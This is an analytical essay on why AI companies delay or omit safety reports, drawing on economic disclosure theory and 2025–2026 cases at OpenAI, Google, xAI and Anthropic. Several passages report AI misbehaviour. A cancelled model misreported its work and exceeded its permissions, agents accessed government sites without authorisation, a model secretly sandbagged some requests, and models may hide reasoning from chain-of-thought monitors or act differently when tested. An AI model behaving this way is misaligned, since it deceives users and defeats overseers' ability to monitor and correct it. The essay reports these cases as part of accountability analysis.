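Sometimes a test is quick and inexpensive but still annoying to run. After readers noticed the problem with o1, an OpenAI engineer said the company had to write more cards than before because progress was so fast. The engineer added that the tests were meant to certify that a model wasn't dangerous, not to measure exactly what it could do.

One interpretation is that the tests were a nuisance. A researcher rushing to finish a model may feel sure that it can't cause a catastrophe, and the fiddly procedure that critics want would take days and seem excessive. If no law requires the procedure, the researcher will probably hurry through it or settle for results from a version of the model that is already available. This can happen without anyone weighing the costs and benefits and deciding against the test.

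People who hold this view propose designing tests that are less unpleasant to run. They count the trouble a test causes researchers as part of its quality, because even a brilliant test is useless if nobody runs it. Ideally, a test would take so little effort that even someone who thought the risks were exaggerated would have no reason to skip it. They think this would work better than criticising companies in public.

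OpenAI's lack of a test for sycophancy fits this view. The computing would have cost almost nothing, but someone would have had to get the test added to the launch process, and there may always have been more urgent work.

xAI's alignment audit fits less well, because the company left it out of the next flagship's card even though the set-up was already done. Making tests and reports convenient can also lower their quality, as when xAI copied an outdated claim about genetic cloning from one card to the next.

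A related argument on AI safety forums is that companies may adopt only protections that cause little delay or extra work, and that safety researchers spend too much time on more demanding ones. Employees tend not to say how little delay their company would tolerate, because that would make it look reckless. Outsiders avoid the subject because they worry that discussing easy measures will make weak safety standards seem acceptable, or because they hope that a company will agree to a modest request after refusing a big one. As a result, researchers may greatly overestimate how much delay and work companies will accept.

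This would make even a week's delay a serious obstacle. The argument is hard to check, partly because if it is right, the best-informed people will keep quiet. But in 2026 both OpenAI and Google went much longer than a week without a new flagship model.

### OpenAI's cancelled release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) called this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons.

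The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, but it was worse at being honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse at staying within its permissions, as it continued tasks without asking and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

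OpenAI said it would concentrate on the safety of future models. Its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). If GPT-6.1 Astra had launched in October as planned, customers would have had it for 17 to 47 days by then. At the invented rate of $5 million a day, OpenAI gave up $85 million to $235 million. Even the lower figure is more than the $70 million cost of a two-week report.

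The true loss was probably smaller, because OpenAI's customers already had new models and another might not have brought in much extra money. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks before the cancellation, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna only the week before.

OpenAI also had unusually strong reasons to be careful. NPR reported that OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its AI agents had gone beyond their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling for the whole industry to slow down. Releasing a model then that deceived users and ignored limits could have harmed the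 company more than losing a few weeks' sales.

The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI can be willing to accept a delay of weeks when it expects serious trouble from launching. It is weaker evidence of how long the company would wait for a report on a model it considered safe.

OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout was also voluntary. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, found it odd that people were debating the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight, so that such choices would not depend only on a company's own process. OpenAI could decide differently if a future delay looked more expensive.

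### Google's wait for a better model

Google delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro even longer, mainly because of its performance. Sundar Pichai had said in May 2026 that the model would arrive in June, but by mid-July it was months behind schedule, according to a Bloomberg News report summarised in Reuters' *Google Gemini launch delayed as tech falls short of internal goals* (2026). That was only a few weeks after the public deadline, so Google had presumably been aiming for an earlier date internally.

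The main problem was coding. Google updated the model's training data in late June, but the results still fell short of expectations. Some of its engineers, researchers and managers were worried because OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing better models. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell nearly 3% after the report. Investors may have been reacting to the model's weakness as much as to its delay, but Google had good reason to hurry.

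Google held back Gemini 3.5 Pro anyway and never released it. On 21 July it released three smaller models, including one for cybersecurity, according to iClarified's *Google Introduces Gemini 3.6 Flash, Flash-Lite, and Flash Cyber* (2026). When it announced Gemini 4 Argon instead, it set no date for a public release, according to Reuters' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026). The public got access only on 13 October, according to Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

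The public therefore waited at least 105 days past the June deadline for a new flagship. At $5 million a day, the delay would have cost Google $525 million, but that figure is surely too high for Gemini 3.5 Pro, because a model that trailed its competitors would have attracted fewer customers. Google also told Reuters that it was "productively engaged" with the American government, which may explain part of the delay.

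The American government caused other delays that summer. OpenAI postponed GPT-5.6 after officials raised national security concerns. Anthropic had to disable its two most advanced models for all users after an export control order on 12 June, and the government lifted the restrictions late that month, once the company had added safeguards. Neither company chose these interruptions, so they don't show how much delay either would accept for safety. But Anthropic's interruption lasted about as long as the two-week report in the example, and it affected models that people were already using.

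Google's wait is stronger evidence because it could have released a weaker version of Gemini 3.5 Pro. In 2025 it did not delay Gemini 2.5 Pro for the roughly 45 days it took to publish the dangerous-capability results. In 2026 it accepted more than twice that delay to give customers a better product. A week's delay evidently did not deter Google when it thought its customers would notice the difference. Programmers notice bad code quickly, but few of them would stop using a model because its safety report was missing. Even a short delay can therefore lead a company to launch without a report if it expects to gain very little by waiting.

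## The view that firms hold back because of what a report reveals or commits them to

A company may withhold a safety report because it expects publication to hurt it. Competitors might use the information, journalists might write about a bad score, or the company might have to act on its own findings. This harm from disclosure, the L in the earlier inequality, could explain why some reports were still missing weeks after a launch, when publishing them could no longer delay it. But economists have an old argument that silence should hurt a company too, because customers will suspect it is hiding something.

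### Why silence should unravel

Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, both published versions of this argument in 1981. They considered a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it. The seller can stay silent but cannot lie. Milgrom concluded that buyers will assume any information the seller withholds is unfavourable.

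Suppose AI models have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its own model's score, and customers pay more for a model they believe is safer. If no company publishes its score, customers guess the average, 50, so every company above 50 gains by publishing. Once they do, customers know that the silent companies score between 0 and 50, and lower their guess to 25. Now the companies between 25 and 50 gain by publishing, which lowers the guess to 12.5. This continues until only a company with a score of 0 has no reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling, and if it worked perfectly, companies would report without a law requiring them to.

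### Why some companies stay silent anyway

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed that unravelling stops early if publishing costs a company something, for instance because competitors can use the information. Call this cost c and measure it in points on the same scale. If every company below some score t stays silent, customers guess that a silent company scores t/2, the average of 0 and t. A company that scores exactly t ends up with t − c if it publishes and t/2 if it doesn't. At the cut-off it is indifferent, so

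t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c

If publishing costs 10, every company that scores below 20 stays silent. A company that scores 15 would be left with 5 after publishing, so it does better to stay silent and let customers guess 10. This happens even though customers treat silence as bad news and their guess is right on average.

The effect of a given dollar cost depends on how much customers care about safety. If each point is worth $1 million in sales, the earlier estimate of $1.15 million for a system card equals 1.15 points, and only companies scoring below 2.3 stay silent. At a cost of $25 million, every company scoring below 50 would stay silent. But if customers care so little about safety that a point is worth only $50,000, the same card's cost equals 23 points, and every company scoring below 46 stays silent.

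Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, showed in 1985 that companies can stay silent even when publishing is free, as long as customers can't tell whether a company has anything to report. Suppose test scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a quarter of companies have no results. Companies with results will then hide any score below about 33, which leaves half of all companies silent. Half of the silent companies have no results and would score 50 on average, while the other half are hiding scores that average about 17. Customers can't tell the two groups apart, so they assume a score of about 33 for every silent company, and a company that scored 20 looks better by staying silent.

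Dye's theory fits Grok 4 quite well, since outsiders couldn't tell whether xAI had any test results to publish. Dan Hendrycks said the company had run the tests, which should have made its silence look worse, but customers may not have noticed his statement.

### Whether customers assume the worst

Unravelling only happens if customers notice that a report is missing and care what it would have contained. A business that buys a coding assistant has good reason to care whether hidden instructions can hijack it. But the business bears almost none of the harm if the model helps a stranger make a weapon, and it may prefer a model that refuses fewer requests.

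Customers also have to trust the report. They can repeat some public tests, but not the ones developers run on a model without its safeguards. Large companies with compliance departments are probably most like the sceptical buyers in the theory, and people who use a free chatbot least like them.

Jin, Luca and Martin tested unravelling on 324 people in a laboratory (*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, 2015). One player, the sender, received a secret number from 1 to 5 and could show it to another player or stay silent. The other player then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and guessers earned more when it was accurate. If unravelling worked, every sender with a 2 or higher would show it, and guessers would take silence to mean 1.

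About 95% of senders with a 4 or 5 showed their number, but most of those with a 2 hid it. Hiding a 2 helped these senders because guessers tended to guess too high. The guessers knew that almost nobody showed a 1, but they overestimated how many senders were hiding a 2 or 3.

Players did learn in one version of the game, where the experimenters revealed the true number after every round and assigned roles at random each time. Their behaviour matched the theory by the end of the 45 rounds. Changing roles without this feedback made little difference, even after the experimenters told players late in the game how often senders showed each number.

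AI companies' customers rarely get such feedback. If a developer hides a poor result on a bioweapons test, its customers will probably never find out, and they can't infer much from the absence of an attack. The experiment can't show how many businesses would misjudge a missing system card, but people seem to make similar mistakes outside the laboratory. Jin and colleagues cite research showing that film studios tend to keep their weaker films from critics until release, and that audiences don't fully realise these films are worse.

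### xAI's lawsuit over training data

xAI has gone to court over a document that would have cost it very little to write. A California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, roughly how much there is and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to models released since 2022.

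xAI sued on 29 December 2025. The next day it posted a limited summary that it said revealed no trade secrets, but it argued that the law demanded more, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The company says that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment and is too vague. The law would "eviscerate" trade-secret protection, xAI told the court in a January motion covered in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026).

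Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March to suspend the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had relied on abstractions and hypotheticals, as PPC Land reported. The company had not alleged that its datasets were unique or its ways of cleaning data distinctive, and had acknowledged that many AI companies' datasets overlap. But the judge saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on free speech.

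xAI appealed, arguing that even a partial account of its sources could show competitors what data to collect. A federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, heard the case on 18 November. It had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), and the law remains in force.

Nearly a year of litigation has almost certainly cost xAI more than writing a fuller summary would have, so it can't be suing to avoid that expense. But the summary probably wouldn't reveal much. OpenAI and Anthropic posted theirs without suing, and *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes both as general, OpenAI's particularly so. If California accepts summaries like these, xAI would have to explain why its own would be more harmful.

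xAI could gain far more from its lawsuit than the secrecy of its datasets. A broad ruling for xAI on free speech could also threaten SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organisation filed a brief supporting California, said one could plausibly conclude that xAI wants no government disclosure requirements for AI at all.

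Fear of losing trade secrets is a good explanation for a thin section on training data, but not for a missing system card. A list of data sources might help a competitor, but the competitor would learn almost nothing about building a better model from Grok's score on a virology test. A developer can publish the score without its training methods, and SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish.

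### Lawsuits and bad press

A safety report can also become evidence in court. If a developer writes that its model gives novices real help with a dangerous task, and someone then uses the model to hurt people, the victims' lawyers can quote the report to show that the company knew of the danger. Jin and colleagues note that economists have suggested drug companies may keep quiet about health risks for similar reasons.

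Withholding the report protects a company only partly, because a court may order it to hand over its internal results. A company that fears lawsuits may therefore do better not to run the test at all. Jin and colleagues also cite a 1985 theory by Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite, in which sellers avoid collecting data on quality so that nobody can later demand it. A developer with this motive might refuse a test even if someone else offered to pay for it.

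Bad press is easier to observe than fear of lawsuits. Gallagher criticizes xAI over the honesty score it published for Grok Code Fast 1, and OpenAI over its admission about its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said the wording of its framework was ambiguous, but Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz both concluded that it wasn't, a dispute that could hardly have happened if OpenAI had published nothing.

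Once a company has published a result, people may also notice when it disappears, as they did when xAI deleted the passage from the Grok 4 card. Jin and colleagues cite a 2011 theory by Michael Grubb that a seller may withhold even good news because disclosing it would make later silence about bad news harder to explain.

However, xAI and Google also got bad press for staying silent. A company worried about headlines has to guess whether a bad score or a missing report will look worse, which depends on how bad the score is.

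### Results that trigger a company's own rules

Some results can have much more serious consequences for a company than embarrassment, because it has promised in its safety framework to act on them. Anthropic promised in its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), that if a model reached a certain level of capability, the company would either have matching safeguards in place or pause.

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies (RSPs) in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting of its RSP. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) describes how the old version affected the company's judgement. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years their models would cross two high thresholds, one for biological and similar weapons and one for automating AI research. The old policy would then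 have required Anthropic to protect its models from theft by state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and Karnofsky thought the public would gain little from it. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", or to say that the company's safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions.

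The evidence was often unclear enough for this pressure to matter. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from its models was low. More than nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

The wording of a threshold can also be unclear. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified its threshold for AI research in version 3.1 of the policy because readers could take it to mean either that AI had doubled the overall rate of AI progress or that it had doubled researchers' productivity.

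The ASL-3 decision also shows that Anthropic could announce an unwelcome conclusion when it could accept the consequences. Karnofsky considered strong protection against jailbreaks ambitious but achievable. The pressure he describes concerned thresholds whose required safeguards seemed unachievable.

Karnofsky had been pushing for a new policy for about a year, so he had an interest in making the old one look bad. But his account is more credible because admitting to the pressure also invited doubts about Anthropic's earlier assessments.

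### Anthropic's new policy

Anthropic released version 3.0 of the RSP on 24 February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's main reason was that the risk of catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down alone, less responsible companies could take the lead, and it would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit". It also argued that the old policy had discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a threshold. Anthropic (2026) said that it wanted to reinforce what had worked well and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

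Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports that cover all its models, including those it uses only internally. Karnofsky expects honesty to be easier in these reports because the company no longer faces "unreasonable self-imposed consequences" for reaching certain conclusions. In the worked example, this corresponds to a lower c. The reports may well be franker as a result, but an alarming finding now gives the public less protection because Anthropic has not promised to stop when it makes one.

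Some readers of the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* were angry. One commented that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another wrote that people had made career decisions based on the promise to pause. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, and that his own earlier writing had discussed escape clauses.

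A commenter also argued that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. This is also a partial reply to Karnofsky's account of the pressure. Anthropic could avoid a ruinous pause by rewriting its policy, as it eventually did, so declaring that a threshold had been crossed perhaps risked something closer to the embarrassment of backing down publicly.

### A separate document for the law

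Just before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic had taken another step that limited what it could be held to. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic had endorsed the bill, but according to Gallagher, it complied by publishing a separate Frontier Compliance Framework rather than using the RSP. The new framework defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Gallagher calls it "significantly thinner" than the RSP and warns that if the most safety-conscious company uses the law to minimise its commitments, others will follow.

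Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as voluntary and as a "living document" that it will continually update. These are understandable reasons for keeping the policy out of a legal filing. A company that sets targets it might miss would take a risk by making them enforceable. If the law holds each company to whatever it has written, the company with the most ambitious framework runs the greatest risk of breaking its own commitments.

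The fine itself can't have worried Anthropic much. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and Gallagher puts the company's revenue at nearly $20 billion a year, so it would take in $1 million in less than half an hour. A public finding that it had broken a safety law would probably have hurt more.

A published document can restrain a company even without a law. Anthropic wrote a report for its board and the public on how it met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky recalls that when staff later considered changing the filters or exempting a customer from them, people often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Karnofsky welcomed this, but a company that wanted to make such changes without explaining them would see it as a reason not to publish.

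### A cost that rises with bad results

The worked example assumed that publishing costs every company the same, but a company with reassuring results has little to fear from it, while one with alarming results may face bad press, lawsuits and its own promise to pause. Suppose the disclosure cost falls steadily from 20 points for a company that scores 0 to nothing for one that scores 100. Writing the report costs one more point. The cut-off is then

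t − 0.2 × (100 − t) − 1 = t/2, which gives t = 30

If someone else pays for the writing, the cut-off falls only to about 28.6, and one or two of every 30 silent companies would start publishing. The loss from disclosure in this example averages 10 points across all companies, but it keeps far more of them silent than a flat loss of 10 would, because it is largest for those that already had the least to gain from publishing.

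This view supports the claim that cost is rarely the obstacle, but only if "cost" means the money a company spends on testing and writing. It undermines the claim if "cost" includes everything the company expects to lose, because the losses from disclosure can be enormous, and they are largest for the companies whose results the public most needs to see. Grants and cheaper tests would hardly reduce these losses. Letting companies report confidentially to a regulator might reduce them, though customers would then learn nothing.

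The cases only partly fit this theory. Google was slow to publish worrying results about Gemini 2.5 Pro's hacking ability, and xAI was slow to publish worrying results about Grok 4's knowledge of virology. But xAI published its worst honesty result on time, and OpenAI published a report on o3 but not on GPT-4.1, even though o3's results were probably more worrying.

Fear of triggering their own rules also doesn't explain why some companies publish less than others. Anthropic took its thresholds seriously enough that Karnofsky felt pressure from them, while xAI exceeded one of its thresholds and released the model anyway. Admitting to a crossed threshold would have had far greater consequences for Anthropic than for xAI, yet xAI launched Grok 4 without a model card.

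## The view that little of value was skipped

Defenders of Google or xAI could argue that a company without a safety report left out little of value, contrary to the assumption behind the explanations so far. The company may have run the tests without publishing them, the model may have been weaker than one it had already tested, and readers might have learned very little from the report anyway. If so, these cases are weak evidence of why developers skip safety measures, because a company that declines a nearly worthless measure might still adopt a valuable one.

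### Tests that only the company has seen

A company can make a model safer by acting on a test result it never publishes. Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before launch, and Hendrycks said xAI had tested Grok 4. A company can also get expert criticism in private. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) notes that several developers already share many details of their tests with outside bodies such as government AI safety institutes. A virologist at an institute is more likely to notice a worrying result than a member of the public is, and publishing a detailed account of a weapons-related test might help someone trying to build a weapon.

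But a company can truthfully say it tested a model even if the test was very poor. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a June 2025 essay from AI Lab Watch, gives several examples. Meta did so little to bring out one model's hacking ability that the score on a set of its tests rose from 5% to 100% when other researchers repeated them with better methods. The model turned out not to be dangerous, but Meta's tests hadn't shown that.

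Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, based on one attempt at each task. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Extra attempts can make a big difference, since a model that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. Users can also try again, so the higher score is probably closer to what the model could do for them.

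Outsiders can find such problems only if they know which tests a company ran and roughly how. Sharing results privately with governments helps less than it might because policymakers, according to Bengio and colleagues, still have limited access to information about how developers test their models. The public may also never learn what an institute found. For example, xAI deleted the British institute's findings from the Grok 4 card within two days.

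### Models weaker than one already tested

OpenAI defended not publishing a safety report for GPT-4.1 by pointing to its stronger models, and Google uses tests of its Pro models to support its claims about Flash. Relying on tests of stronger models is often sensible. If a company has only a few good testers, they will probably prevent more harm by spending a month on its strongest model than a week on each of four models.

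Comparing a model to a stronger one is reassuring only if the stronger one is safe. Anthropic said in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities but that Claude Sonnet 4 did not, and repeatedly noted that Sonnet was less capable. AI Lab Watch objected that a model can be weaker than Opus 4 and still be dangerous. OpenAI had a stronger case with GPT-4.1, because it had judged that the more capable o3 fell short of its threshold for biological weapons. But it also described its models as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, so the margin was small.

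A weaker model can also behave worse, as Grok Code Fast 1 did. In Google's own tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 4.1% more unsafe text than the previous Flash model and 9.6% more unsafe image captions, according to OECD's *Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents. Google was planning to open Gemini to children under 13 at the time. A test of how well a Pro model can plan a cyberattack would not have revealed the increase in unsafe output.

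OpenAI provided an even clearer example when it disclosed a training mistake. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. If training also rewards or penalises the reasoning, the model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts, so OpenAI has a policy against grading it. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that the company accidentally graded the chain of thought while training several models, including the small GPT-5.3 mini and GPT-5.4 mini. The mistake did not affect the newer GPT-5.5, so examining only that model would have missed it.

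Even a small change to a model that has passed its tests can alter its behaviour, as OpenAI found when its update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT sycophantic. The risk is greater when a company lets people download a model, as Meta did with Llama 4, because they can fine-tune it (train it further on their own examples). *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) warns that safety properties "do not automatically transfer to derivatives" of such models. It proposes a checklist on which developers state whether they repeated their safety tests after further training and compared the results with the original model's.

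### How little some cards establish

The complaint that the reports themselves have little value is harder to answer. A company writes its own system card, chooses most of the tests and decides which results count as dangerous. AI Lab Watch examined reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which were doing more than most developers, and concluded that the reports mostly didn't support the companies' safety claims.

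OpenAI gave results for o3 from four biology tests. The model did so well on one that OpenAI said the test was "reaching saturation", meaning that it would soon be unable to measure improvement. On the other three, OpenAI's models matched or substantially outperformed human experts. The company still concluded that o3 was below its threshold, but didn't explain why or state what result would have changed its mind. Anthropic was equally vague about some hacking tests. It wrote that Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, but didn't give a score. Sonnet 3.7 had already succeeded on two of the three.

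Reed and colleagues reached a similar but milder conclusion by comparing the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a checklist of what outsiders need to know to judge a biological or chemical test. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. For each of 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met it partly or fully, but no report met any of the other seven. No company gave an example question, a full account of how it had drawn out the model's abilities, or a specific result that would have proved its conclusion wrong.

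Small omissions can change how a result looks. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores only with those of older Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The comparison overstates the model's relative performance on the virology test, because the experts took a harder version. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which introduced the checklist, points out that a model also looks less dangerous if the company reports only tests run with safeguards on, since users may later find a way around them.

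Longer cards don't necessarily solve the problem. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, nostalgebraist wrote that the best defence of a 120-page report's conclusions was that the company "might have had other reasons for thinking so". Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In the same card, Anthropic included the British institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, but put it under a reassuring headline.

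A candid card is also only as informative as the tests behind it. Models have quickly approached perfect scores on most of the publicly described multiple-choice tests of biological risk, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that disclosure becomes much less effective once a model can recognise a test and change its behaviour.

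It is also unclear how much safety frameworks reduce risk, even when a card reports the results they call for. Bengio and colleagues describe the frameworks' effectiveness as uncertain. The frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk used in aviation and nuclear power. Outsiders have rarely assessed whether companies follow their frameworks, partly because most frameworks are recent and no standard audit exists.

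However, Bengio and colleagues give the scarcity of public information as another reason, and missing cards make that scarcity worse. The critics also needed the cards to find the flaws in them. For example, OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 had both scored 59% on the virology test, which SecureBio designed. OpenAI had used an easier version than SecureBio recommends. When SecureBio ran the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the newer model was better at virology.

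Some of the flaws would take very little effort to fix. AI Lab Watch thinks it "should be easy" for companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, but it thinks better testing and real accountability would take more effort.

### Cards that outsiders put to use

Sometimes a published card has led a company to change what it was doing. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it disclosed in the 319-page system card that the model would deliberately give weaker answers to some requests for help developing advanced AI, and that users would not be told. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that Anthropic had left this out of its launch announcement.

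Researchers found the passage within hours and were furious. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that by the next day Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the restriction visible. The company had expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic, so without the card users might have taken a long time to notice it. The change made Anthropic more honest with its customers but not obviously safer, since the restriction was meant to slow dangerous AI development.

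Anthropic made the same kind of training mistake that OpenAI made with its small models. It disclosed in a risk report that it had exposed the chain of thought to the training process in about 8% of episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. It had reported an earlier, smaller error in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, and another report showed that it had done something similar with Opus 4. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discussed all three incidents and argued that Anthropic's procedures weren't reliable enough for more dangerous models.

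The essay also estimates that Anthropic staff could probably have noticed the Mythos mistake in a few hours by checking 100 random samples from the training of earlier models. A process for catching such errors in advance might have taken one person a couple of weeks, or about $40,000 at the salary assumed earlier. Redwood calls its account of what went wrong speculative, but suspects that many teams could each have made the mistake and that nobody was responsible for checking all of their work. If that is right, Anthropic skipped a cheap precaution mainly because of poor organisation, rather than because of the price or a fear of disclosure.

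In the same essay, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake. OpenAI later used a new automated system to discover errors of its own, and showed Redwood a draft of its account before publishing it. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI then added answers to all of the reviewer's most important questions. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI that the damage was probably small, but wrote that the evidence would not convince anyone who suspected the company of reporting selectively. OpenAI left the amount of training out of its account because it considered that information commercially sensitive.

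A published card can also help outsiders check whether a company has kept its promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project used OpenAI's report on GPT-5.3-Codex to argue that the company had released a model with "high" cybersecurity risk without the safeguards its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not, though it admitted it had no definitive test for this. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law. This example is weaker than the other two because OpenAI did not concede the point.

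This kind of criticism can make a candid company look worse than a secretive one. Critics could reduce this unfairness by asking the candid company's competitors whether they have made the same mistake, and treating a refusal to answer as worse than a flawed report.

### What to infer from a missing report

The view that little of value was skipped is therefore partly right. A missing card is fairly weak evidence that a company is careless about risk, because careful companies sometimes keep their results private and a long published report can still be unconvincing work from a careless company. It is stronger evidence that the company does not accept public accountability.

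In an invented example, half of all companies are careful about risk and publish 80% of their reports on time, while the careless half publish 60%. If each company releases the same number of models, a missing report raises the chance that its developer is careless from 50% to 67%. The same companies can also be divided into a half that accepts public accountability and publishes 95% of its reports on time, and a half that resists it and publishes 45%. A missing report then raises the chance that its developer resists accountability from 50% to 92%. Companies publish 70% of their reports overall in both cases, so the difference comes only from how closely each attitude is linked to publishing.

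Grok 4 readily answered questions about weapons at launch, which is better evidence of carelessness at xAI than the missing card. The evidence against Google is weaker, since it published a partial card after three weeks and the model reached none of Google's critical levels.

The two attitudes are probably related, because a company that avoids scrutiny also loses the chance to have outsiders catch its mistakes. In its criticism of xAI, AI Lab Watch wrote that current tests "matter little directly" but can indicate a company's ability and willingness to do good safety work later, when models are more dangerous. By that reasoning, a report can be useful evidence about a company even if it proves little about the company's current model.

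## Whether richer firms report more

Several groups of researchers have scored AI developers on what they disclose or promise, and wealth predicts the scores rather badly. Apple, one of the richest companies in the world, came last in one comparison, and two start-ups finished in the top three of another. If a shortage of money kept developers from publishing safety information, richer companies should publish more.

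Wealth might not predict the scores even if money affects how much companies report, because almost every company in these comparisons can easily afford a report. A system card costs about $1.15 million by the earlier estimate, and a company with $1 billion can pay that almost as easily as one with $100 billion. A shortage of money would mainly affect the scores of the smallest developers.

### Four scorecards

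Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored all 16 companies that had signed. They counted only what each company had published itself by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), and Amazon and Meta (66.7% each). IBM scored 53.3%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50% each, and Cohere about 43%. Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI each scored 36.7%, and Apple scored 13.3%.

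Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, which may explain part of its score. But Adobe, a large and profitable software company, had as much time as the start-up Stability AI and scored no higher.

All 16 companies had published what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. OpenAI scored highest but missed the items on its models' limitations and appropriate uses. Those take only a few paragraphs to cover, yet OpenAI had met much more demanding items, such as testing for every risk named in the commitments.

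SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, scored twelve safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). It left out model cards, partly because larger companies publish more documents, which might have given them an unfair advantage.

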